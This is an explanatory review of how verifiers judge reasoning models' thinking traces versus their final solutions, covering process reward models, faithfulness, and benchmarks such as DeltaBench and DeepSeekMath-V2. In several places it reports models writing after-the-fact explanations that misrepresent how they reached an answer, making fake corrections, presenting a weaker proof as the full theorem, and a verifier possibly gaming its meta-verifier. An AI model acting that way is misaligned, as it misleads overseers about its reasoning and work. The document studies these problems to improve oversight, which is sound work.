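# Checking a reasoning model's final solution or its full thinking trace

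## What a reasoning model writes and what a verifier can read

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out its working at length before it gives its answer. OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 were early examples. The working can run to thousands of words and include guesses, abandoned attempts and corrections. The model then usually writes a short, orderly explanation that ends in the answer.

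A verifier is a program or a second model that judges this output. Developers use verifiers to pick the best of several attempts at a problem, filter training data, supply the reward during training, and score models on benchmarks. Whoever builds a verifier must decide whether it reads the long working, the short explanation, or a rewrite by another model. These texts can contain different errors and different information about where the answer came from.

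### From prompt to answer

Xiong, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Faithfulness of Thinking Drafts in Large Reasoning Models*, write the output of a reasoning model M on a prompt x as

M(x) = (T, G, y).

A reasoning model writes a thinking trace T, a sequence of steps t₁, …, t_K, and then a final solution. The final solution consists of a written explanation G, which some outputs lack, and an answer y. The trace is also called a thinking draft, thinking tokens or a reasoning trace. "Chain of thought" is an older and looser term for any step-by-step text, so it can mean T, G or both.

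A language model generates all three parts in a single process, one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time, and each token depends on everything before it. Given x, the model generates the trace T, which ends with a marker. It then generates G from x and T, and finally y. The marker can be a simple tag. For example, the prompt templates in *PrAg-PO* (2026), a method for training models on mathematics under varied prompts, instruct the model to put its reasoning between one pair of tags and its answer between another. Because T is generated before G, nothing in G can have influenced T.

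Training explains much of the trace's ragged shape. In reinforcement learning, the model tries many problems and a reward strengthens whatever led to success. The DeepSeek-AI team (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe rule-based rewards from components such as an answer matcher, a code executor and a format checker, none of which examines the argument. Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, conclude that such rewards favour traces that help the model reach right answers but do not require the trace to be a valid derivation. In a long trace, the model may also revise or contradict what it wrote early on, which the DeepSeek-AI team give as one reason the final reward is so hard to predict from a partial response.

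### Who writes the shorter texts

Three shorter texts can take the place of the trace, and they have different authors.

| Text | Who writes it | What the writer has in view | What it is for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking trace | the reasoning model | the prompt | reaching an answer |
| Final solution | the same model, straight after the trace | the prompt and the trace | explaining the answer to the user |
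| Condensed solution | usually another model | a finished trace or solution | giving a verifier something short and linear to check |
| Provider summary | usually a separate model that the provider runs | the trace | showing users the gist in place of the trace |

*OPV* (Wu, Kong and colleagues, 2025) uses condensed solutions. A separate model, DeepSeek-V3, cut long outputs down to the steps that contribute to the final result, removing failed attempts, repeated calculations and assumptions that the solver itself had overturned. If a verifier finds a mistake in a condensed solution, the condensing model may have introduced it. That model may also have repaired a mistake in the original without anyone noticing.

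A final solution does not have this problem, since the solver wrote it. However, the solver can reason afresh while writing the solution, and Xiong and colleagues found that it often does, so the solution should not be treated as a summary of the trace. Each provider sets its own rules on how much of the trace users see, and an outside verifier that receives only the provider's summary cannot check it against the trace.

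### Judging answers and judging steps

Outcome verification compares y with a reference answer. It takes little compute and is nearly exact for most mathematics problems, but it requires a known correct answer and does not examine T or G. Process verification judges the steps of a piece of reasoning. Its main advantage is that it can catch false positives, which are solutions that an outcome check accepts although the reasoning is unsound.

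A learned verifier can do without the reference answer. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, define the two main designs. Write a response as steps s₁, …, s_n. An outcome reward model gives the whole response a single score,

r = R(x, s₁, …, s_n),

and its developers often train it on labels that record whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) gives every step a score of its own, in the light of the steps before it:

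r_i = R(x, s₁, …, s_{i−1}, s_i).

The meaning of a PRM's step score depends on the labels the PRM was trained on. With correctness labels, a high score means that the step is true and follows from the earlier steps. With value labels, it means that a solver continuing from that step will probably reach the right answer, which developers estimate by running many continuations and counting the successes. The two kinds of score can differ, because a true step may lead to a dead end and a solver may recover from a false one. Both kinds of model are called PRMs, so it helps to check which labels a PRM was trained on before treating its scores as judgments of logic.

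Verifiers also differ in what they output. A discriminative verifier outputs only a number. Its developers typically build it by replacing the part of a language model that predicts the next token with a part that predicts a score. A generative verifier is a language model that writes a critique before giving its verdict. Liu and colleagues describe one design in which the verifier works through a solution in words, and the score is the probability it then assigns to a word such as "Yes". Generative verifiers take longer to run, but a person can read the critique to see the reasons given for the verdict.

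Human annotators of step-by-step solutions often give only a first-error label, which marks the earliest wrong step. Wu and colleagues number the steps from 0 to n − 1 and label each solution with the index of its first incorrect step, or −1 if there is none. They stop at the first error because later steps rest on a faulty premise, even when they look fine in isolation. This rule makes sense for a linear argument, where each step depends on the last, but it fits less well when the solver makes a bad guess, discards it and starts again.

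Most of these ideas predate reasoning models. Cobbe and colleagues trained verifiers on school mathematics in 2021, Uesato and colleagues compared outcome with process supervision in 2022, and Lightman and colleagues followed in 2023 with a large set of human step labels. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do science, credits the work on step-level supervision with showing that such supervision can catch errors that final-answer checks miss.

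### Correctness, validity and faithfulness

A check on a model's output can try to answer any of three questions.

1. Correctness: is the answer right?
2. Validity: is each written step true, and does it follow from what precedes it?
3. Faithfulness: does the text reflect what actually produced the answer?

People often ask one of these questions and report the result as if it answered another. *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), for example, defines verifying a reasoning trace as deciding whether the answer it reaches is correct. That is worth knowing, but it is a question about the answer. *Apodex Discovery* (2026), which deals with AI agents for scientific discovery, distinguishes outcome verification, which evaluates what the solver produced, from process verification, which evaluates how the solver produced it. This description of process verification is reasonable for agents, because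 their records include actions and the environment's responses, which are events that took place. It claims too much for written reasoning. Finding every step true and well supported establishes that the reasoning is valid, but checking the steps cannot show whether the model used them to reach its answer.

A valid argument starts from what the problem states and contains no bad step, so if it ends in y, then y is correct. A correct answer can still come with a terrible argument. Faithfulness is independent of both validity and correctness. An accurate record of a lucky guess is faithful but proves nothing, while a textbook proof written after the fact may be valid in every line and still misrepresent how the model found the answer.

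The gap between correct answers and valid reasoning is easy to document. Puduppully and colleagues trained small models from scratch on iGSM, a synthetic set of school mathematics problems whose generator records which quantities each step should use. A program can therefore check a trace line by line. It tests whether the trace parses, whether it uses only names already defined, whether the arithmetic is correct, whether each step uses the right inputs, and whether the last step defines the requested quantity. In one sample problem about organs in a salt marsh, there are 21 salivary glands per manatee and 21 manatees per marsh. A trace that adds the number of manatees instead of the number of glands would get the right total, but the program would reject it.

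The models trained only on valid traces, for problems of up to 15 operations. At 15 operations, 0.5% of correct answers (20 of 4,047) came with an invalid trace. At 23 operations, 31.6% did (750 of 2,376), and just over half of those 750 traces passed every check of syntax and arithmetic, so their errors could be found only by comparing them with the problem. A further experiment showed that a trace can evidently help a model reach an answer without being an argument for it. The researchers scrambled roughly the first 30% of the sentences in each training trace, and the resulting model still solved 75% of 15-operation problems, although none of its traces was valid. A model trained to answer with no trace solved 25%.

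These are tiny models on artificial problems, and Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating to frontier systems. They also don't claim to have measured faithfulness. For larger models, Wu and colleagues ran their verifier over a widely used set of DeepSeek-R1 solutions that had been filtered by final answer alone. They estimated the share of false positives at 7.0%, which they report is close to what human experts found.

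Faithfulness is harder to check because it concerns what happened inside the model, and a verifier has only text. Most studies therefore look for indirect signs. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 models questions with misleading hints. In 55.4% of the cases where a model followed the hint, words referring to the hint appeared in the trace but not in the answer text. Young distinguishes this keyword count from faithfulness itself, but it shows that whether a check finds anything can depend on which text is checked.

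### Six points on a circle

A small problem illustrates the distinctions. Six points lie on a circle, and a chord joins each pair. No three chords meet at a single point inside the circle. How many regions do the chords divide the disc into?

Imagine two models, A and B. Model A starts its trace with small cases. One point gives 1 region, two points give 2, and then come 4, 8 and 16. The numbers double each time, so the model writes down 32 for six points. Then it counts again. It takes the five-point figure, which has 16 regions, and adds a sixth point on the circle. The five new chords cross 0, 3, 4, 3 and 0 of the old ones. A chord that crosses k others runs through k + 1 regions and cuts each in two, so the new chords add 1 + 4 + 5 + 4 + 1 = 15 regions, and 16 + 15 = 31. The model discards 32, looks for a general argument, and arrives at

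C(6,4) + C(6,2) + 1 = 15 + 15 + 1 = 31,

where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n.

Model B's trace is one line long. The model writes that it remembers this puzzle and that the answer is 31.

Both models then write the same final solution, word for word:

> The undivided disc is 1 region. If we draw the chords one at a time, a chord that crosses k earlier chords adds k + 1 regions, one for the chord itself and one for each crossing. The total is therefore 1 + (number of chords) + (number of crossings). Every pair of points gives one chord, so there are C(6,2) = 15 chords. Every set of four points gives one crossing, where the diagonals of their quadrilateral meet, so there are C(6,4) = 15 crossings. The crossings are distinct because no three chords meet at a point. The answer is 1 + 15 + 15 = 31.

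The outputs are (T_A, G, 31) and (T_B, G, 31). Outcome verification accepts both. Process verification of the final solution also accepts both, with a first-error label of −1, because the derivation is sound. Even a better verifier would have to give both the same verdict, apart from random variation between runs, because its inputs x, G and y are identical for the two models.

Checking the solution is still useful because it can catch faulty reasoning behind a correct answer. Suppose model C explains that the numbers double, which gives 32, but that one region disappears at the centre, where the three long diagonals meet, leaving 31. The problem rules out any such meeting. Outcome verification would accept this solution because the answer is correct, but process verification should reject it. The solution is a false positive, though it may also be a faithful account of how model C reached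 31.

A verifier has to read the traces to tell A from B. T_A contains a derivation, but also a false step that the model later withdrew. Any step-by-step scorer needs some way to handle that step. T_B contains a correct number and no argument, so a validity check has almost nothing to examine.

The traces also provide evidence about faithfulness, though more for model B than for model A. In model B's output, 31 appears before any derivation, so the derivation did not produce that 31, and the final solution does not show how model B found its answer. The derivation may still have served as a check. If it had come out at 30, the model might have changed its answer, but testing this would require intervening on the text. For model A, the order of events is consistent with the derivation having produced the answer. However, nothing in T_A rules out that model A also had 31 stored and that the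 recount had no effect on its answer.

None of this matters to someone who only wants a proof, since the proof is good whichever model it came from, but it does matter to someone who set the problem to find out whether the models can count regions. Model B's right answer is weak evidence that it could solve a variant whose answer it has never seen. Its derivation is slightly stronger evidence, since the same formula gives 57 for seven points, but a derivation is easier to write when the answer is already known.

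## Checking the thinking trace step by step

Model A in the circle example guessed 32, then recounted and got 31, so its trace contains a false step that the model later corrected. To check such a trace with a process reward model (PRM), a developer splits the trace into steps, has the PRM score each one, and combines the scores into a verdict. Researchers developed this procedure for short, linear solutions, and it has problems when applied to traces.

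### Steps, scores and verdicts

The simplest way to divide a trace into steps is to split it at blank lines. *ReasonFlux-PRM* (Zou, Yang and colleagues, 2025) splits traces this way, and *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2026) does the same with solutions. But a blank line is only a formatting habit, so one step may be a single line of algebra and the next a paragraph with four claims.

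A developer can also split the trace at words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", which often begin a new attempt or a check. This produces longer steps, each of which tends to follow one approach. But a "Wait" does not mean that the step before it contains an error. *First Try Matters* (2025) examined what reasoning models write after they first reach a candidate answer, and found that these reflections mostly confirm the answer rather than correct it.

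He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Detect Errors in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning?*, split each trace at blank lines and then had GPT-4 group the pieces into sections, each covering one sub-task. This spared their human annotators from labelling many steps too small to matter.

A discriminative PRM can score all the steps in one pass. In Jia and colleagues' version, a language model reads the whole text. A small classifier then uses the model's internal state at the blank line after each step to compute the probability that the reasoning so far contains an error.

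Suppose a PRM scores model A's trace in five steps: the small cases (0.95), the doubling pattern (0.90), the guess of 32 (0.10), the recount to 31 (0.85) and the general formula (0.95). With these illustrative scores, the verdict on the whole trace depends heavily on the rule for combining them.

| Rule | Full trace, ending in 31 | Same trace, had it stopped at 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 0.10 | 0.10 |
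| Product | about 0.07 | about 0.09 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Last step | 0.95 | 0.10 |

If the developer accepts anything above 0.5, the minimum and the product reject a trace that ends in the right answer. The mean accepts that trace, but it would also have accepted the wrong answer 32. Only the last-step rule gets both cases right. It ignores every earlier score, so it works only if the PRM's score for the last step accounts for any earlier error that the model never fixed.

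The minimum and the product are even harsher on long traces. A trace of 100 sound steps that each score 0.99 has a product of 0.37. If a PRM has an independent 1% chance of wrongly giving each sound step a low score, a sound 100-step trace has a 63% chance of getting at least one low score, which is enough to make the minimum low. The mean is too lenient on long traces, because one fatal error among 100 steps barely lowers it.

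Jia and colleagues use a compromise. Their PRM outputs error probabilities p₁, …, p_n, so a high number is bad, and they pool them as

p̂ = Σ w_i p_i, with w_i = exp(p_i/α) / Σ_j exp(p_j/α).

A small α brings p̂ close to the largest error probability, and a large α brings it close to the mean. If we subtract model A's scores from 1 to get error probabilities, p̂ is 0.38 at α = 1 and 0.90 at α = 0.1. Jia and colleagues designed this rule for training a PRM from final-answer labels alone. When they used the maximum instead, the PRM learned to give a meaningful score only at the last step, which effectively made it an outcome reward model. Their rule avoids that, but it still gives model A's withdrawn guess more weight than any other step.

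### Errors that the model takes back

A better pooling rule cannot solve the problem, because part of it lies in the labels. Jia and colleagues state the assumption behind first-error labels formally. Let y_i be 1 if the first i steps contain an error and 0 if they do not. Then

y_{i+1} ≥ y_i,

since adding steps to a faulty text cannot make the fault go away, and the label for the whole text is the maximum of the y_i. This is what they call the weakest-link principle: a chain is correct if and only if every step is.

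Model A's five steps would get the labels 0, 0, 1, 1, 1. The recount and the general formula are both sound, and neither uses the number 32, but the first-error rule still labels them 1. A PRM that had learned these labels perfectly would score the steps at about 0.95, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10. The mean would fall to 0.43, and the last-step rule would reject the trace too. The last-step rule worked above only because the imagined PRM did not follow first-error labels.

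Value labels, which forecast whether the solver will get the right answer, have a different problem. A reasoning model that habitually rechecks its work will often recover from mistakenly writing 32, so that step might well be labeled 0.8. That label would be a reasonable forecast, but it would not help anyone find the mistake.

One remedy is to change the labels. *Beyond the First Error* (2025) introduces two for reflective reasoning. "Error propagation" marks steps that rest on a flawed premise, and "error cessation" marks the point where a reflection stops the error. Under this scheme, model A's guess is labeled an error, the recount ends it, and the formula is labeled correct. The researchers had a language model label the steps, and the PRM they trained on those labels beat other open-source PRMs at judging both steps and whole solutions. They acknowledge that the labels can only be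 as accurate as the model that wrote them.

Jia and colleagues sketch a second remedy in an appendix. They represent the reasoning at each moment as a graph whose nodes are claims and whose arrows are inferences. Ordinary steps add nodes, while a retraction deletes some. The PRM then scores only what is left. A step has improved the argument if the error probability falls and weakened it if the probability rises. They offer this as a conceptual extension, and their main method assumes reasoning without self-correction.

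Both remedies depend on deciding when the model has really withdrawn a claim, which can't be determined from the wording of the trace alone. In one experiment in *FoE* (2026), a study of how errors spread through traces, the researchers inserted prompts that pointed out an error. The model sometimes corrected the error, but in other cases it denied it, left it standing, or produced what the researchers call a fake correction. A verifier that treats a claim as withdrawn whenever it reads "Wait, that's wrong" would miss some of these errors.

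Tainting later steps also multiplies the verifier's own mistakes. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) presents an interactive tool for diagnosing reasoning errors. In one example, a trace correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The tool's external fact-checker retrieved a related but different claim and marked the statement as refuted, and the tool then flagged 18 steps in a row. Propagated errors of this kind accounted for 44.48% of the sound steps that the tool wrongly flagged.

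### Older reward models on traces and on final solutions

This suggests that a PRM trained on tidy solutions should do badly on traces, and Zou and colleagues tested this. They took 1,000 problems from s1k, a human-curated collection, with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini Flash Thinking. They scored every step with Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, a large PRM, and averaged the scores over each trace. The two models' score distributions overlapped heavily, although R1's traces scored somewhat higher on average. The distributions separated more clearly when the PRM scored the final solutions instead.

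Zou and colleagues conclude that the PRM has a limited ability to tell good traces from bad ones. It is hard to draw that conclusion from this test, because they did not establish independently that one model's traces were better than the other's. A PRM that scored both models' traces alike might have been right.

Their next test is more informative. They had a PRM score 59,000 Gemini traces with final solutions and kept the 1,000 with the highest average scores. They then fine-tuned a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, on those 1,000 and measured its accuracy on four benchmarks: the 2024 and 2025 AIME mathematics competitions, MATH500, and GPQA-Diamond, which contains graduate-level science questions. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

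| How the 1,000 samples were chosen | AIME24 | AIME25 | MATH500 | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 16.7 | 20.0 | 68.4 | 34.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the traces | 33.3 | 26.7 | 77.0 | 39.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, scoring the final solutions | 36.7 | 26.7 | 77.8 | 40.9 |
| By people (s1k) | 33.3 | 33.3 | 78.8 | 41.4 |

The second and third rows directly compare checking the trace with checking the solution. Checking the solution scores the same or higher on every benchmark, but the gaps are small. The difference is one problem out of 30 on AIME24 (3.3 points), four out of 500 on MATH500, and three out of 198 on GPQA-Diamond. These gaps total eight problems and have no error bars, so a second fine-tuning run could easily change the result.

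The comparison with random selection is much more lopsided, and it is evidence against the claim that older PRMs cannot evaluate traces. Selecting by trace scores from the 72B model raised accuracy on MATH500 from 68.4% to 77.0% and doubled it on AIME24, so those scores evidently carry information. Other PRMs did far worse. Fine-tuning on the samples that Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B selected from traces left the model below the random baseline on all four benchmarks. Zou and colleagues are therefore right that a PRM can make the training data worse, but whether it does depends a great deal on the PRM.

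The experiment measures which samples make good training data. A trace in which the model makes an error and later withdraws it might be excellent training data, since a smaller model could learn from it how to recover. Nobody labelled the errors in these traces, so the results don't show whether the low-scoring steps were the wrong ones.

### A reward model built for traces

Zou and colleagues attribute the weakness of older PRMs to their training on final solutions, which do not branch and are more coherent from step to step than thinking traces. They train their own model, ReasonFlux-PRM, on traces paired with solutions, and compute three numbers for each trace step t_i.

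The first is alignment:

align_i = sim(Φ(t_i), Φ(g_i)).

Here g_i is the corresponding step of the final solution G, Φ is a pretrained encoder that turns text into a vector, and sim is cosine similarity, which is high when two vectors point in similar directions.

The second is quality:

qual_i = J(t_i | x, t₁, …, t_{i−1}, G).

J is the verdict of a strong language model, such as GPT-4o, on whether the step is logically sound. The model receives the problem, the earlier steps and the final solution.

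The third is coherence:

coh_i = log [ exp(sim(Φ(t_{i−1}), Φ(t_i))/τ) / Σ_{t′∈N} exp(sim(Φ(t_{i−1}), Φ(t′))/τ) ].

The formula gives a high value when a step resembles the previous step more than it resembles the steps in N, a sample from unrelated traces. The constant τ controls how sharply the formula separates close matches from distant ones.

The step reward is a weighted sum of the three, with weights from a softmax over the same three numbers:

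r_i = w_align · align_i + w_qual · qual_i + w_coh · coh_i, where w_k = exp(k_i) / (exp(align_i) + exp(qual_i) + exp(coh_i)).

This weighting is odd for a verifier because the softmax gives the most weight to the highest component and the least to the lowest, whereas under the weakest-link principle the lowest would decide the score. For example, a step that stays on topic but is wrong might have alignment 0.8, coherence 0.5 and quality 0.1. A plain average would give it 0.47, and the softmax gives it 0.55.

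Another reward is for the trace as a whole. GPT-4o reads the trace and solution and writes a template, a short list of the main steps. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct then tries the problem five times while following the template, and the reward r_final is the share of attempts that reach the correct answer. ReasonFlux-PRM learns to predict both kinds of reward. To score a new output, it adds the average of its predicted step rewards to a multiple of its predicted r_final.

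The alignment term is meant to penalise steps that wander off topic, using the final solution as the standard. For model A, the guess of 32 would probably score low, as intended. But the small cases could also score low, even though they were sound and useful, because they don't appear in the final solution either.

A more serious problem arises when the solution is bad. In the circle example, Model C wrote a solution in which the number of regions doubles to 32 and one region then vanishes at the centre. A trace step that proposed the doubling would resemble that solution and get a high alignment score, while a step that counted the crossings correctly would get a lower one. The formula can't detect this because it is based on the assumption that the response is good.

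Zou and colleagues added the quality term to avoid punishing useful steps that the solution leaves out. This helps, but the judge also reads the solution, and a bad solution may sway it. Only r_final compares anything with a known correct answer. The alignment formula also pairs the i-th step of the trace with the i-th step of the solution, as though both had the same number of steps. Zou and colleagues call this a modelling assumption, and it is a strong one for a trace that contains guesses, backtracking and restarts.

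ReasonFlux-PRM nevertheless does well in the paper's tests. A model fine-tuned on the 1,000 samples chosen by its 7B version scored 40.0% on AIME24, 33.3% on AIME25, 84.8% on MATH500 and 47.5% on GPQA-Diamond. This beat fine-tuning on the human-selected samples on every benchmark except AIME25, where the two tied. The gain on MATH500 amounts to 30 problems, which is harder to put down to luck. However, one appendix describes selecting the samples from OpenThoughts-114k, a set of DeepSeek-R1 traces that also supplied the PRM's training data, while another refers to the 59,000 samples from which the older PRMs selected. If the pools differed, some of the gain may have come from the pool.

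ReasonFlux-PRM also beat older PRMs at picking the best of up to 16 attempts at a problem, judged by whether the chosen attempt had the right answer. The attempts came from a model already fine-tuned on selected traces.

Zou and colleagues present case studies that show scores for individual steps. In one, the solver must maximise −a² + 1/b², and wrongly says that this means minimising −a². ReasonFlux-PRM gives the four steps before this error 0.983, 0.996, 0.503 and 0.895, then gives the error 0.297 and the next step 0.238. The step scored 0.503 correctly states that −a² is at most −4, but derives this from an inequality that only shows −a² to be at most 0, so the PRM may have detected a real gap. The solver never retracts a step in this trace, so the example does not test how the PRM scores retracted steps, which is the case that calls for a PRM built for traces.

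### Finding labelled errors in long traces

To test whether verifiers can locate mistakes in traces, researchers need traces in which people have marked the mistakes. DeltaBench, which He et al. built for this purpose in February 2025, has 1,236 traces from QwQ-32B-Preview, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking: 562 on mathematics, 373 on programming, 154 on physics, chemistry and biology, and 147 on general reasoning. The average trace has 4,418 tokens in 16 sections. The team used automatic checks to select traces likely to contain errors, and recruited annotators with master's degrees and doctorates to read them.

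The annotators marked every section that contained an error, not just the first. They also recorded whether each section was useful, whether it changed strategy, and whether any reflection in it worked. They judged 27% of the reasoning redundant and about 67.8% of the reflections useless, meaning that those reflections did not lead to the right answer. A verifier that reads the whole trace therefore processes a lot of text that made no difference to the answer.

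The main score is F1 on the faulty sections, computed for each trace and then averaged. F1 is high only if the verifier finds most of the faulty sections (recall) and most of the sections it flags are faulty (precision). The verifiers were PRMs and what He and colleagues call critics, which are general language models prompted to list the faulty sections.

| Verifier | Type | Recall | Precision | F1 |
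|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo-128k | critic | 57.2 | 37.4 | 40.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | critic | 49.9 | 35.4 | 37.8 |
| GPT-4o | critic | 36.5 | 32.5 | 30.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | PRM | 30.3 | 35.0 | 29.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | critic | 29.2 | 32.7 | 28.4 |
| o1-preview | critic | 27.9 | 30.6 | 27.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 28.2 | 29.4 | 26.4 |
| Skywork-o1-Qwen-2.5-7B | PRM | 2.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

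Even the best verifier missed more than 40% of the faulty sections, and most of its flags were false alarms. Reasoning models were no better as critics than other models. DeepSeek-R1 scored 36% lower on its own traces than on those from other models. Most verifiers were best at spotting calculation errors and worst at spotting strategy errors.

The PRMs' F1 scores depend partly on how the researchers turned numerical outputs into flags. He et al. flagged any section whose score was more than one standard deviation below the average across the dataset. They also measured, without a threshold, how often the section a PRM scored lowest in a trace was faulty. This was 31.6% of the time for Skywork's 7B model, despite its F1 of 2.2, and 49.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B. The scores of these PRMs were better for ranking sections within a trace than for flagging errors with one threshold across all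 traces.

The critics' F1 was highest on traces of 1,000 to 3,000 tokens and fell markedly at 4,000 to 7,000. The PRMs' F1 was steadier but lower, and He and colleagues suggest that it was steadier because a PRM works through the sections in order, while a critic has to take in the whole text at once. This may be right, but hard problems also tend to produce long traces, so harder mathematics could account for part of the critics' decline.

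A later experiment supports their explanation. *Probabilistic Soundness Guarantees in LLM Reasoning Chains* (2025) presents ARES, a method that checks a reasoning chain claim by claim. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, ARES had the highest F1 of the methods tested on DeltaBench, while the same model did poorly when it judged the whole chain at once. The advantage disappeared with Qwen3-4B, a small model that tended to approve whatever claim came next, so checking claim by claim seems to help only if the verifier can judge individual claims.

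These verifiers are all old, and newer ones are far stronger on other benchmarks. Wu and colleagues found that most long reasoning models score above 90 at detecting whether a solution in ProcessBench contains an error. However, the ProcessBench solutions come from models that do not write thinking traces, and their mistakes are more elementary. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) reports a score of 85.3 for GPT-5.4 on Hard2Verify, a harder step-level benchmark where the strongest PRMs reach only 35 to 60. The same study used DeltaBench for some of its tests but ran most of them on Hard2Verify because Hard2Verify is smaller and cheaper.

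The 85.3 on Hard2Verify and the 40.8 on DeltaBench are not comparable because they measure different things. Hard2Verify uses balanced F1, which combines the share of wrong steps the verifier catches with the share of sound steps it accepts, and leaves out precision. Suppose a verifier gets 85% on both counts and reads a trace in which one step in ten is wrong. Of every 100 steps, it will flag 8.5 wrong ones and 13.5 sound ones, so its precision is 39% and its ordinary F1 is 53. Today's verifiers are surely better on long traces than those of early 2025, but we can't tell by how much from the Hard2Verify score.

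### What a verdict on the trace predicts about the answer

Puduppully and colleagues used a nearly error-free program to check traces on iGSM, a set of synthetic school mathematics problems. Their experiment can therefore help test whether a correct verdict on the trace tells us if the answer is right. They ran the program on 4,096 problems at each level of difficulty. The model had trained on problems of up to 15 operations.

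| Operations | Correct answers | Correct answers with an invalid trace | Share of correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4,047 | 20 | 0.5% |
| 20 | 3,410 | 256 | 7.5% |
| 23 | 2,376 | 750 | 31.6% |

These figures give the share of correct answers that came with an invalid trace. A developer who relies on a verifier needs the reverse, the share of invalid traces that end in a correct answer. The counts allow a lower bound on that share. At 23 operations, the model got 1,720 problems wrong and reached 750 correct answers through invalid traces. If every wrong answer also came with an invalid trace, there were 2,470 invalid traces, so at least 30% of invalid traces ended in a correct answer. The same calculation gives at least 27% at 20 operations and 29% at 15. A program that always answered zero would score only about 15%, so an invalid trace is clearly compatible with real progress on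 the problem.

A valid trace is a much better sign of a correct answer, but it can still give the wrong one, because the program does not check whether a step should have added or multiplied its quantities.

The kinds of errors that occur in traces with correct answers also matter. Of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations, 352 did not parse and 377 had a step that used the wrong inputs. None failed on arithmetic, but the verifiers on DeltaBench were best at spotting calculation errors. A verifier that mostly rechecks arithmetic would have found nothing wrong with the 377 traces that used wrong inputs.

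How well a verdict on the trace predicts whether the answer is right also depends on how the solver learned to write traces. Puduppully and colleagues trained one model on traces that belonged to other problems. On problems of up to 15 operations, it answered 82% correctly, but none of its traces was valid. A model that wrote no trace got 88%, so the traces were not helping. For another model, they shuffled the words in roughly the first fifth of each training trace. At 20 operations, it answered 84% correctly, about as well as the model trained on clean traces, and again none of its traces was valid. A perfect verifier would have rejected every trace from both models, so its verdicts could not have separated the right answers from the wrong ones.

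These percentages come from tiny models, but even the clean model in the table, which was trained on error-free traces, showed a weaker link between trace and answer on problems harder than those it had trained on. A developer who filters answers by checking their traces should therefore measure how many correct answers the filter discards, using problems as hard as the ones the model will face.

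## Checking the final solution without the trace

A verifier that reads only the final solution judges the argument the solver presented as finished, so it does not have to work out which claims the solver later took back.

### The procedure

A program deletes the trace from the solver's output, then puts the problem, the final solution and instructions into a fresh context. A generative verifier writes a critique that ends with a verdict in a fixed format. Depending on the verdict, the program accepts the solution, returns it with the critique for revision, or rejects it. Many systems repeat this cycle until a solution passes or the attempts run out.

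The instructions determine what the verifier judges. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, trained a verifier of this kind with a standard prompt to check whether the final answer is correct. For proofs, they changed the prompt to have it check whether each step is correct. One proof, about hockey players voting for a captain, reached a true conclusion through a faulty fourth step. Heimdall judged the conclusion correct but rejected the proof. Under the standard prompt, the same critique could have led it to accept the proof.

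Heimdall had trained only on problems with definite answers, but it did well on a small test of ten olympiad proofs. Experts judged two of them correct and eight flawed. Heimdall accepted both correct proofs and rejected seven of the flawed ones.

### When the solution is enough

A valid written proof establishes its result no matter how the solver found it, as with the derivation that models A and B shared in the circle example. A verifier that only has to judge validity therefore does not need the trace.

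Reading the trace could even make the verdict worse. Suppose model A had explained in its trace why every four points give one crossing, but had only asserted in its solution that there are 15 crossings. A verifier that read both might fill this gap in the solution from the trace and approve a proof that readers of the solution alone could not follow.

Checking the final solution without the trace requires the solution to contain an argument. Shi and Jin observed that the text after the trace sometimes reaches the answer in a single sentence. A verifier can then do little except solve the problem again and compare answers.

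The solution also has to prove the right statement. In *QED*, An, Ye and colleagues (2026) present an open-source system that writes proofs for research problems. They found that models sometimes change a quantifier, add a stronger assumption, or prove a special case and present it as the full theorem. Every line of such a proof may be valid, so QED's verifier compares the problem statement word by word with the original before a separate stage checks the steps.

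### Grading the proof and checking the critique

*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trains a verifier to give each proof one of three grades: 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if its overall logic is sound but it has minor errors or omitted details, and 0 if it has a fatal error or critical gap. The solution that models A and B share would presumably get 1. If it left out the remark that the crossings are distinct, 0.5 would be reasonable. Model C's solution should get 0 because it makes a region vanish at a meeting point that the problem rules out.

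To train the verifier, the team collected 17,503 competition problems, generated proofs, and had mathematicians grade a sample. The verifier lists the issues it finds in a proof and predicts a grade s′. If the expert's grade is s, the verifier earns

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|.

This reward has a loophole because it does not depend on the issues on the list. The verifier could correctly give model C's solution 0 while listing an arithmetic error that does not exist, and still earn the full reward. A solver that revised its proof in response would then try to fix the wrong thing.

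Shao and colleagues address this with a meta-verifier, a model that reads the problem, the proof and the critique. It judges whether the reported issues exist and whether they justify the grade. The verifier's reward becomes

R_V = R_format · R_score · R_meta,

where R_format checks that the output has the required form and R_meta is the meta-verifier's score for the critique. Because the terms multiply, a correct grade earns nothing if the critique scores 0.

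The critiques' average quality score rose from 0.85 to 0.96 on validation data, and the grades stayed as accurate as before. But the meta-verifier assigned these quality scores, and it had also supplied part of the training reward. The verifier may partly have learned to write critiques that the meta-verifier scores highly, so an independent judge might find a smaller improvement.

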